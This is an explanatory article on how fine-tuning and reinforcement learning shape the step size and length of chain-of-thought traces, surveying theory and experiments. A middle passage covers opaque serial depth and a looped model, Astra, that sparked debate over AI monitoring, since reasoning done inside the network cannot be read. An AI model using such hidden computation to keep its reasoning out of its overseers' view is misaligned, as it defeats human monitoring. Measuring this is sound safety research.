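# How Training Sets the Size of Reasoning Steps in Language Models

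## Steps, traces and a single forward pass

A large language model that works through a problem usually writes some text between the question and the final answer. This text is the trace, which most researchers call a chain of thought. Traces for the same problem can differ greatly in step size. A model adding up a long bill might write a subtotal after every item, or after every fifth item, or go straight to the total. Writing every subtotal takes more tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time), and so more time and money. Writing fewer leaves more of the arithmetic inside the network, where the model may get it wrong and nobody can read it. The step size results from training, which may use example traces, rewards for correct answers and penalties on length. Developers rarely choose it directly.

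### How a transformer writes a trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, formally describe how a transformer produces text. It generates each new token in one forward pass. The model first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a code for its position. The vectors then go through a stack of L layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. The model uses the last vector at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. The new token is added to the end of the sequence, which becomes the input for the next pass.

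Within a pass, information moves only upward. A position at one layer can draw on earlier positions at the layer below, so, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out, nothing travels further than L steps. A longer question gives the network more to process in parallel but adds no layers. Information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token. Once a model has written "14", the next pass takes in 14 at the lowest layer and can use every layer to work on what follows. A trace of T tokens therefore provides T passes in a row, each able to build on results written in earlier passes.

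Writing a trace before answering makes a large difference to which problems a transformer can solve. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can handle at a depth that does not grow with the input. With T tokens of trace, and vectors whose size grows slowly with the input, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a trace growing only as the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one growing in proportion to the input adds more on sequential problems. These positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

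### Operations, steps and granularity

An operation is the smallest unit of work into which somebody divides a task, such as one addition or one lookup of a fact. A step is a stretch of the trace that ends by stating a result which later text can use. Step granularity, written g, is the number of operations per step:

operations = g × steps

A larger g means coarser steps. The notation comes from *Zipping the Thought*, in which Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of arithmetic with traces of different coarseness. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so values stay between 0 and 22 however long the chain gets.

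Take a chain of four operations in that arithmetic: start at 5, add 9, multiply by 3, subtract 4, multiply by 6. Adding 9 gives 14. Multiplying by 3 gives 42, which leaves 19. Subtracting 4 gives 15, and multiplying by 6 gives 90, which leaves 21. Matsutani and colleagues distinguish explicit, composed and implicit traces, and the chain looks like this in each form:

| Form | What the model writes | Steps | g |
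|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5 + 9 = 14; 14 × 3 = 19; 19 − 4 = 15; 15 × 6 = 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Composed | (5 + 9) × 3 = 19; (19 − 4) × 6 = 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Implicit | 14 × 3 = 19; 15 × 6 = 21 | 2 | 2 |

Explicit steps state every operation and every result. Composed steps state every operation but skip some results, here 14 and 15. Implicit steps also leave out operations. The last row omits adding 9 and subtracting 4, so the model has to find those operations in the question and carry them out without writing them down.

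The implicit row follows the templates that Matsutani and colleagues used, in which an implicit step still prints the last operation of its group and the number that operation acts on. At g = 2 this number is the skipped result itself, so 14 and 15 still appear, but without their derivations. At g = 4 the implicit trace would be the single line 15 × 6 = 21, without 14 or 19. The implicit form at g = 2 therefore requires less serial work between written results than its name suggests. The model can write 14 after one hidden operation and 19 after one more, whereas the composed form puts two operations between the last written result and 19.

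A step normally takes several forward passes, one per token. Writing "(5 + 9) × 3 = 19" takes nine if every number, sign and bracket is a token. The extra passes do not raise the limit on serial computation. Because 14 never appears as a token, the addition and the multiplication must both fit within the depth of one pass through the layers before the model outputs 19.

Chains do not always divide evenly into steps. For example, five operations at g = 2 make two steps of two operations and one step of one, so g for the whole trace is an average.

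The number of operations also depends on how one divides the task. In the chain above, the first three operations together amount to multiplying by 3, because 27 − 4 = 23, which is 0 modulo 23. The whole chain amounts to multiplying by 18, so a network with that shortcut would need one operation instead of the four in the question. The value of g therefore describes a trace relative to a chosen division of the task, and the network's own method may be quite different.

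### Three ways to shorten a trace

A model can drop redundant text, such as a restatement of the question or a second calculation of 5 + 9 as a check. It can write the same steps in fewer words, so that "adding 9 to 5 gives us 14" becomes "5 + 9 = 14". It can also merge operations, as in the composed and implicit traces, which is the only one of these changes that affects the step size.

A token count alone does not show which of these has happened. If each number, sign and bracket counts as one symbol, the explicit trace above has 20 symbols and the composed trace has 18, so doubling g removed only two symbols. The bare list "14, 19, 15, 21" has only four numbers, but it gives a result for every operation and keeps g at 1. A shorter trace can therefore have finer steps than a longer one. Finding g requires matching the written results to the operations, and repeated operations count each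 time they are done. A trace that works through all four operations twice has eight operations and eight results, so g is still 1, even though the question required only four operations.

Real training data tend to mix the three. Matsutani and colleagues also had a language model rewrite worked solutions to mathematics problems in composed and implicit styles, with a target for both of about a third to a sixth of the original length. For the composed style, they told the model to remove repeated explanations as well as minor intermediate values. The resulting traces presumably have larger steps than the originals, but some unknown part of the reduction in length comes from cutting repetition.

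On tasks that need serial work, He and colleagues argue that a trace can be compressed until only the steps that rely on earlier steps remain, and that cutting further lowers accuracy to what the model could manage without a trace. This claim goes beyond their theorem, which covers only traces that a fixed number of passes could have produced. Merging operations in pairs (g = 2) halves the number of steps, but that number still grows with the input, so the theorem does not settle this case.

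### What depth allows and what training achieves

Single-pass capacity is the work a given trained model can do reliably without writing an intermediate result. It cannot exceed what a network of the same depth could compute with the best possible weights, and it may be much less.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable points such as written tokens. They redraw the network as a circuit whose gates take at most two inputs each, and count the gates along the longest path. Multiplications that can run in parallel together add one to the depth. A sum of n numbers adds about log₂ n, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest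 circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is likely intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tighten the definition of a readable point and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

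serial depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the size of the vectors, S is the length of the sequence, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 32 layers, vectors of size 4,096 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, and the total is 2,624. Doubling the vector size adds only 4 per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

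These units are much smaller than the operations of a task. A network may need many gates in a row for one multiplication modulo 23, so a depth of 2,624 does not mean 2,624 hidden operations. Ordinary training does not change the depth either. Sheffield and colleagues note that it stays the same even when a model is trained to do several steps of its trace in one forward pass. Such a model makes more use of the layers it already has.

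Changing the architecture can raise the depth. A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before producing a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which running the block k times per token folds k consecutive steps into each written token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, interprets this as a sign that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But a model of modest depth may still be able to do a lot in a single pass. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026),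 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition problems without writing anything.

Experiments on small networks show both the limit from depth and the shortfall from training. He et al. trained transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a group, which is a set with its own multiplication rule, under which order can matter. For the group A₅, networks without a trace kept the running product correct for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The counts grow faster than the number of layers, presumably because a network can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time.

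For another group, A₄ × Z₅, a circuit of fixed depth can provably get every product right. Yet four-layer networks got only one in four right on sequences of 128 elements, the accuracy expected from computing the part of the product that does not depend on order and guessing the rest. He and colleagues attribute this to training failing to find the solution. That is plausible, but the fixed depth required may be more than four layers, so a lack of depth could account for part of the gap.

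### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further on example traces and answers. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token in the example more likely. The examples therefore set the target for g. A model trained on composed traces has to produce composed steps, even if it cannot yet compute them reliably. Matsutani and colleagues found that coarser examples take more data to learn from.

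Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require example traces. The model writes its own attempts, called rollouts, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one. Training then makes the tokens of successful rollouts more likely. In the basic version, the check does not cover the trace, so any step size that leads to 21 in the chain above gets the same reward. The model can therefore move away from the step size it learned in SFT, as models did in experiments by Matsutani and colleagues.

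Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each question the model samples a group of rollouts, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the group has eight rollouts, as in the runs of Matsutani and colleagues, and two of them reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All the tokens in a rollout share its score, so a coarse step that was right by luck gets the same score as a careful one. If all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward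 signal.

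## Why each model and task has a best step size

Training can push a model towards many step sizes, but accuracy tends to peak at an intermediate size that depends on both the model and the task. At each new step, the model has to copy numbers and choose what to do next, and it can make a mistake in either. Smaller steps give it more chances to make these mistakes. Larger steps give it fewer, but the model has to compute more within each step and is more likely to get it wrong.

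### The error trade-off

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A task has 24 operations and the model does g of them per step, so it writes 24/g steps. Whatever the size of a step, the model has a 99% chance of setting it up correctly. Its chance of then computing the result correctly is 1 − 0.001g². Any mistake ruins the final answer, so

accuracy = (0.99 × (1 − 0.001g²))^(24/g)

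A stronger model, which computes large steps more reliably, has 0.00025 in place of 0.001.

| Operations per step (g) | Steps | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 12 | 84% | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 86% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 85% | 92% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 93% |
| 8 | 3 | 80% | 92% |
| 12 | 2 | 72% | 91% |
| 24 | 1 | 42% | 85% |

The weaker model does best with three operations per step and the stronger one with six. At g = 1 the two perform almost equally well, because nearly all the errors there come from setting up steps, and the stronger model is no better at that.

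When errors are rare, the total risk for the weaker model is roughly the number of steps times the risk per step, or (24/g) × (0.01 + 0.001g²) = 0.24/g + 0.024g. As steps get coarser, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which is at g ≈ 3.2 for the weaker model and g ≈ 6.3 for the stronger one. A task ten times as long multiplies both terms by ten, so the best g stays the same and the model needs ten times as many steps. However, a poor choice of g lowers accuracy more on the longer task. With 240 operations, the weaker model gets 22% right at g = 3 and only 7% at g = 1.

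### The accuracy model of Wu and colleagues

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, work out this trade-off in general form. Their model of accuracy is

A(N) = α × [(1 − σ(T)) × (1 − E(N, M, T))]^N

- A(N) is the probability that a trace of N steps ends in the right answer.
- T is the number of operations in the task, which stands for its difficulty.
- M is the capability of the model.
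- σ(T) is the chance of an error in writing any one token of a step's question, such as the "14 × 3" in "14 × 3 = 19".
- E(N, M, T) is the chance of computing a wrong result for a step whose question is correct.
- α collects the factors that do not depend on N.

The constant α comes from counting tokens. Before its result, a step with g operations has g operators and g + 1 numbers, or 2g + 1 tokens. Over the whole trace, this adds up to 2T + N tokens. The model has to write 2T of them however it divides the task, so they go into α = (1 − σ)^(2T). Dividing the task into more steps increases the other N tokens, one per step, because each new step has to repeat the result of the last one.

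For a simple case, the theory assumes that both kinds of error grow in a straight line: σ = T/C, where C is the greatest difficulty the model's training covers, and E = T/(NM), which is the same as g/M. Accuracy then rises and falls as N grows, with its peak at

N* = T × Z / (M × (Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which takes a number x and returns the w for which w × e^w = x. The theorem as stated has a misprint inside W₋₁, so the form used here follows its proof. Dividing T by N* gives the best step size, g* = M × (1 + 1/Z). For example, if T/C is 0.01, Z is about −1.15 and g* is about 0.13 × M. A model with twice the capability should therefore take steps twice as large.

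Wu and colleagues prove that the best number of steps rises with T and falls with M. They also prove that the best step size rises with T, which it does not do in the invented example. The results differ because Wu and colleagues assume that σ is larger in longer tasks. If copying gets riskier as tasks get longer, it is better to copy less often. With a fixed σ, the best step size in their model would not depend on T either.

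When a step's error rate rises in a straight line with its size, the peak is rather flat. Doubling the step size doubles the error rate but halves the number of steps, so the expected number of wrong results barely changes. With M = 24, T = 24 and T/C = 0.01, the part of the formula that depends on N is 28% at g = 1 and 32% at g = 3. Real networks probably have a sharper peak, since a step that exceeds what one pass can compute should fail far more often than a straight line implies. For a wider class of error functions, Wu and colleagues prove that very long traces always fail and give a lower bound on the best length. This bound moves with T and M in the same directions as the best length does in the straight-line case.

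All versions assume that the model never recovers from a mistake. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as just another way to divide a task, but a model that corrects its own mistakes would lose less accuracy from having many steps.

### Experiments that set the step size directly

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on nested sums such as 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), keeping only the last digit of each result. The nesting puts the additions in a single chain, so each step of the trace can contain one addition or several. In composed steps of two additions each, the example becomes (2 + 1) + 3 = 6, then 5 + (4 + 6) = 5.

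The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and had five to nine layers. The researchers trained them all on the same data, with 12 to 80 additions per problem and 1 to 12 additions per step. A control token between the question and the trace specified the step size, so the researchers could change it at test time without changing the problem or the network. They tested 100 questions for every combination of problem length and step size.

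The six-layer network's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. On longer problems, accuracy peaked with more steps, and each step was also larger. Deeper networks did best with fewer steps. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was highest, at 96%, with five steps of about five additions each. Reinforcement learning later moved a network towards the same number of steps.

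The training losses support the theory's split between two kinds of error. The loss on the tokens that write out the sum differed by a factor of about three between steps of one addition and steps of twelve, while the loss on the tokens that give the result differed by a factor of about 10,000. Depth made no clear difference to the loss on writing out the sum.

These results are good evidence that a best step size exists, because only the step size varied. Its exact value is less certain. With 100 questions per setting, a measured accuracy can easily be off by five percentage points, which makes the top of a flat curve hard to locate. Addition is also an easy case, since the order of the numbers does not affect the sum and a network can add several pairs at once. The best steps are presumably smaller for tasks where each operation needs the result of the one before.

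Wu and colleagues also found that, on problems with 32 and 64 additions, a six-layer network trained on traces of the best length beat a nine-layer network trained on a mixture of lengths. Part of the advantage may come from practice, because a network that sees only one step size per problem length gets more examples of it. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues note that developers often reuse the same traces for different models, whatever their capability.

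The evidence for large models is less direct. Wu and colleagues tested several Qwen2.5 models, each on 30 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled 60 solutions per question. They varied the length of the solutions by putting worked examples at three levels of detail in the prompt, and counted each line as a step. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The best length was also longer for questions that a model got wrong more often. Solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones, but the researchers picked the best length from the same samples, so some gap would have appeared by chance. Lines can also contain different numbers of operations, so the larger models may have merged operations less than the drop in line count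 suggests.

### An optimum from different assumptions

A best length also follows from a theory that does not mention operations at all. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among K possible answers. From general assumptions about how smoothly a network fits its training data, they estimate that the error rate of a choice among m options grows in proportion to

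m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here D is the number of training examples, and d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary (not the vector size, as before). A trace replaces one large choice with a sequence of n smaller ones. If each has m options, then m^n = K, and the total error is proportional to n × m^(2/d). This is smallest when

m = e^(d/2) and n = (2/d) × ln K

In an invented case with d = 4 and K = 10,000, answering directly gives a relative error of 100. Two steps with 100 options each reduce it to 20, and five steps with about six options each reduce it to 12.6. With ten steps the error rises again, to 15.8, because even a very easy choice adds some error. The trade-off has the same form as in Wu and colleagues, although step size here means the number of options a step decides between.

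The two theories agree that stronger models should write fewer steps. Nadgir and colleagues reason that a larger network captures more of the directions in which inputs vary, which raises the effective d and lowers n. They object that the earlier theory relies on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty, and they reject using the best trace length as a measure of how hard a task is. In their tests with small transformers, extra steps reduced accuracy when each choice had few options and improved it when there were many, as their theory predicts. They also varied the prompts for two large models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3. Error was mostly lowest at intermediate lengths, but the hardest group of problems had no clear optimum, and they do not regard this as proof.

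For long chains of dependent operations, the theory of Wu and colleagues seems to fit better. A chain of arithmetic modulo 23 has 23 possible answers whether it contains 4 operations or 400. If d stays the same, the formula of Nadgir and colleagues gives both chains the same best number of steps, even though the longer one needs a hundred times as much serial work.

*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) offers a third explanation, based on underfitting and overfitting. Traces that are too short fail to fit hard tasks, while long ones make a large model more prone to overfit. In the paper's experiments, the best length also rose with difficulty and fell with model size. Since three quite different theories predict a similar pattern, the pattern alone cannot confirm any of them.

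### Critical lengths

*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) measures which kind of difficulty goes with longer traces. It describes each task as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. To check whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, for example, a machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and one move per bit. The number of moves is the run length. A task can have a long run and few states, or the reverse.

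The study covered 15 models and ten tasks, including tracking a position in an array, following swaps between players and predicting the output of short programs. The researchers gave the models no instructions about length. They sorted the answers by token count and called the count with the highest accuracy the critical length. Every combination of model and task had one. Across the 11 models with reported correlations, critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length and only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.

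In several of these tasks, the number of states depends on how many values the answer could take. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against the theory that the number of possible answers sets the best length, while the strong correlation favours theories based on serial work.

A simple regression on run length and number of states predicted the critical length of new problems fairly well. Keeping only answers near the predicted length raised average accuracy by 0 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a filter can work even if length has no effect on accuracy, as long as unusual lengths are a sign that something went wrong. Lee, Rush and Vafa suggest that very long traces often contain backtracking and wrong turns. They also point out that nothing about an automaton explains the decline in accuracy, because a model that has reached the right final state could stay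 there indefinitely.

### Token complexity

Researchers can also vary the length of a trace through the prompt. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some prompts limited the number of words, tokens or steps, and others specified bullet points, only numbers, bad grammar or Chinese. Most results fell close to one curve of accuracy against average token count. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o got 42% right with no trace, 79% with an ungrammatical trace of 189 tokens and 81% with its usual trace of 586.

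The researchers conclude that the length of a trace matters far more than its form, though their figures show that form has some effect. When they asked GPT-4o to abbreviate words, it used 275 tokens and scored 74%, which was lower than the score with the ungrammatical traces that were a third shorter.

They also propose that each question has a token complexity for each model, a number of tokens below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. Using the best threshold for each question, they correctly classified 90% to 97% of the answers as right or wrong. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because they fitted the thresholds to the same answers, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong can be fitted perfectly regardless of answer length.

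From these thresholds they estimated the lowest average token count that would keep accuracy at its maximum:

| Model | Test | Usual trace | "Be concise" | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K (school word problems) | 266 | 190 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 586 | 415 | 121 |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) | 635 | 505 | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GSM8K | 200 | 136 | 18 |
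| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 324 | 227 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH-500 | 373 | 283 | 105 |

To reach the minimum, a model would have to predict each question's threshold exactly, spend that many tokens on the questions it can solve, and spend none on the rest. Still, the figures suggest that these models don't need a lot of what ordinary traces contain, whether that is intermediate results, wording or repetition.

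### Changing the length and keeping the plan

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) separated length from content more carefully. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A language model compared the plans with the numbers masked and judged whether they matched. For GSM8K, a program first checked that both traces contained the same arithmetic operations in the same arrangement.

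On MATH-500, models that had learned to reason through their own training runs did no better with the longer trace (a difference of −0.5 percentage points, 95% interval −1.0 to 0). A group of DeepSeek models trained on a larger model's traces did 1.9 points better with it. Some models without reasoning training also did better with longer traces on GSM8K, by as much as 7.9 points, but as a group they showed no clear gain on MATH-500.

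Wang and Reid then labelled what the extra tokens did. Checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common when the longer trace won than when it lost, but restating and elaborating were not. In a separate test on six models, they padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the concise traces, while fuller reasoning of similar length was 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded traces.

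Token count alone is therefore unlikely to produce the curve that Lee, Che and Peng found. A ten-word limit forces a model to leave out intermediate results as well as wording, so written work falls along with token count. When Wang and Reid kept the work roughly constant, most of the effect disappeared. Wording may still matter a little. When they had models rewrite traces at greater length with the same facts, operations and values, accuracy typically rose by 1 to 4 points, depending on the rewriting model.

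### Why length does not reveal step size

As the four-operation chain showed, a token count reflects wording and repetition as well as step size:

tokens = (operations / g) × tokens per step

A correlation between length and accuracy could therefore come from a change in the number of operations, in g or in the wording.

Mistakes can also make a reasoning trace longer. A model that takes a wrong turn may notice, go back and try something else, and still fail. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers are significantly longer than right ones. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), choosing the shortest of several attempts at a question raised accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all tests. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences in difficulty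 between questions, but an attempt can still be long because it went wrong. For one model in the study by Wang and Reid, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all samples and about zero when they compared only traces with the same plan.

Step size may still have an effect despite their result. Two traces with the same plan probably have steps of similar size, so matching the plans may have removed most of the variation in g. To measure the effect of g, an experimenter has to set it directly while keeping the operations the same, as Wu and colleagues did with their control token.

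## Learning step size from written examples

A model soon learns to write steps the same size as those in its training examples, but it may need far more training before it computes large steps correctly. Many training traces have a step size that nobody planned. People who write solutions leave out what they find obvious, large models write traces for small ones, and developers shorten traces to save tokens.

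### How the loss passes on a step size

SFT makes the tokens of an example trace more likely by lowering the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the example | question and earlier tokens of the example)

In the composed step (5 + 9) × 3 = 19 (mod 23), the token after the equals sign is 19. A model that gives 19 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, while one that spreads its probability evenly over the 23 possible values has a loss of about 3.1. Unless the model memorizes the example, it can lower this loss only by doing both operations inside the network. A model that can't yet do both would be more likely to reach 19 if it wrote 14 first, but any probability it puts on 14 leaves less for 19 and raises the loss.

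In the implicit step 15 × 6 = 21, the hard token is 15, because the model has to find "subtract 4" in the question and apply it to the 19 from the previous step.

Brackets, operators and copied numbers follow a regular pattern, so a model can learn to write composed steps long before it can compute them correctly. The examples also contain only correct results, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. When the model is in use, all its later steps build on any wrong result it writes.

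### Coarser steps take more training

Matsutani and colleagues measured how much training each step size needs. Their problems state the chain of operations in sentences such as "The number of cats equals the number of celery times 4." These sentences come in random order, mixed with irrelevant ones, so the model has to find each operation as well as carry it out. A composed or implicit step at g = 2 begins by naming a quantity two links along the chain, so the model has to find the quantity in between without writing its name.

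The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations. Each model was trained on 768,000 problems, using each problem once, in 16,000 updates of 48 problems. The test problems were longer, with 32 to 104 operations, and included 336 problems at each of ten lengths.

At every model size, coarser traces took more updates to reach the same accuracy. Every training problem was new, so more updates also meant more data, and this experiment alone cannot separate the two. With enough training, though, coarse steps can work well. The researchers tested some of their 3-billion-parameter models five times each with random sampling, and the average accuracies were:

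| Model | Trace | 32 operations | 64 operations | 96 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Explicit | 99.8% | 96.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Composed | 99.9% | 97.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Implicit | 99.9% | 97.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explicit | 100.0% | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Composed | 100.0% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Implicit | 99.0% | 96.5% | 81.6% |

On the longest of these problems, the Llama model did 11 points better with composed steps than with explicit ones. The error trade-off predicts this for a model that can compute the larger steps, since such a model has fewer steps to set up. The Qwen model did slightly better with explicit steps. The five tests repeat only the sampling, so they do not show how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models.

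The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. Qwen3.5-Flash rewrote the solutions to 5,586 of the harder MATH training problems in the composed and implicit styles. Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the originals and on each rewritten version for two passes, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions. The model needed more training on the rewritten solutions than on the originals. Larger steps may explain this, but the rewrites were also in another model's style, which could take time to learn. The second pass repeated the same problems, so the experiment does not show how much new data the coarser styles would need.

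The order of the steps matters too. In another experiment, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter models on problems with 8 and 16 operations and tested them on up to 128. Some traces worked forward from the first value. Others worked backward from the question, rewriting the answer in terms of earlier and earlier quantities. A third kind solved parts of the chain separately and combined them. Models trained on forward or backward traces could solve longer problems, although backward traces took more data, while models trained on the third kind could not. To follow that kind of trace, a model has to use several partial results at once, whereas a forward trace requires only the latest. The difficulty of a step therefore probably depends on both the number of earlier results it uses and the number of operations it contains.

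### New problems or repeated ones

A developer with few examples can train on them repeatedly. To test this, Matsutani and colleagues trained the same two models on either 384,000 problems once or 6,000 problems 64 times, with 8,000 updates in both cases. Using new problems instead of repeating old ones helped more when the models learned from composed and implicit traces than from explicit ones, so for coarse steps the variety of problems matters as well as the amount of training.

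The researchers also tried a single pass over the 6,000 problems, which takes only 125 updates. Training for 64 passes instead of one improved accuracy on long problems with composed traces but reduced it with implicit traces. They suggest that implicit traces encourage memorization or overfitting to particular lengths, because they show only the last operation of each group.

Overfitting to length seems the better explanation. After 64 passes, the models still did well on new problems of the lengths they had trained on, which they could not have done by memorizing individual answers. Their accuracy fell as the problems got longer, and it fell most for implicit traces. The models had apparently learned a method that works for 8, 16 and 24 operations but breaks down on longer problems. When data are scarce, Matsutani and colleagues recommend training for several passes on composed traces,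 and advise against repeating implicit traces.

### Models that can only work in pairs

Training on coarse steps can also stop a model from taking smaller ones. At g = 2, or two operations per step, a problem with 25 operations has one left over after twelve steps. Matsutani and colleagues trained models on 384,000 problems with g = 2, so the training data contained no steps with a single operation. They tested the models on problems of every length from 25 to 104 operations.

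The models solved problems with even numbers of operations but failed on odd ones, where accuracy stayed close to the 4% expected from guessing. They had learned from SFT to write operations only in pairs, which left one over in odd-length problems. Unfamiliar length cannot explain the failures, because the models solved problems with 26 and 30 operations, which were also new to them. The arithmetic is also unlikely to be the cause, since one addition or multiplication of small numbers should be easier than two. Reinforcement learning on odd-length problems later taught the models to handle the leftover operation.

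### Gaps in written solutions

People rarely keep to one step size when they write solutions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduces the term "thought leap" for a place where a solution skips steps that its next line depends on. In one example, the problem is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The answer is 16, because there are 15 possible totals, from 2 to 16. The original solution uses the number 15 without explaining where it comes from, so g rises for that step only.

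To measure the harm, the researchers deleted random lines from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K after every ten. Averages over the last five tests show a steep decline:

| Lines deleted from each solution | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| One | 65% |
| Two | 54% |
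| Three | 34% |
| All except the last | 15% |

With a batch size of 128, these runs covered only about 26,000 solutions. Coarse steps take more data to learn, so longer training might have narrowed the differences, although accuracy had mostly levelled off by the end. Random deletion also makes coarse steps harder to learn, because the model cannot predict from the question which line to leave out, whereas the traces of Matsutani and colleagues skip results at regular intervals.

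The researchers then tried to repair existing data. They removed one to three steps from complete solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, CoT-Bridge, to find and fill the gaps. On test solutions, 78% of the gaps it reported were real. They applied it to NuminaMath, a collection of 859,000 solutions from exams, competitions and online forums, where it inserted about 1.6 million steps, or nearly two per solution.

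Training on the repaired solutions instead of the originals raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six mathematics tests from 43.9% to 49.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 52.9% to 56.3%. Repairing the MetaMathQA training set produced gains of 1.4 points for the Llama model and 3.4 for the Qwen model. Model-written solutions also have gaps, and repairing a set generated by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised average accuracy by 3.0 points.

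Smaller steps may account for only part of these gains. The inserted text came from a capable mathematics model, so the trained models may also have learned from its writing. To check this, the researchers inserted generated steps at random positions. The Qwen model then gained only 0.6 points on NuminaMath but 1.8 on MetaMathQA, more than half of its gain when the steps filled real gaps.

Another test suggests that the scores are noisy. The researchers removed some of the inserted steps from NuminaMath, based on their position in the solution, and trained the Qwen model again. Removing the steps in the middle, 56% of the total, lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Removing those at the end, only 2% of the total, lowered it by 3.0 points. So few steps seem unlikely to matter that much, and some of the difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs.

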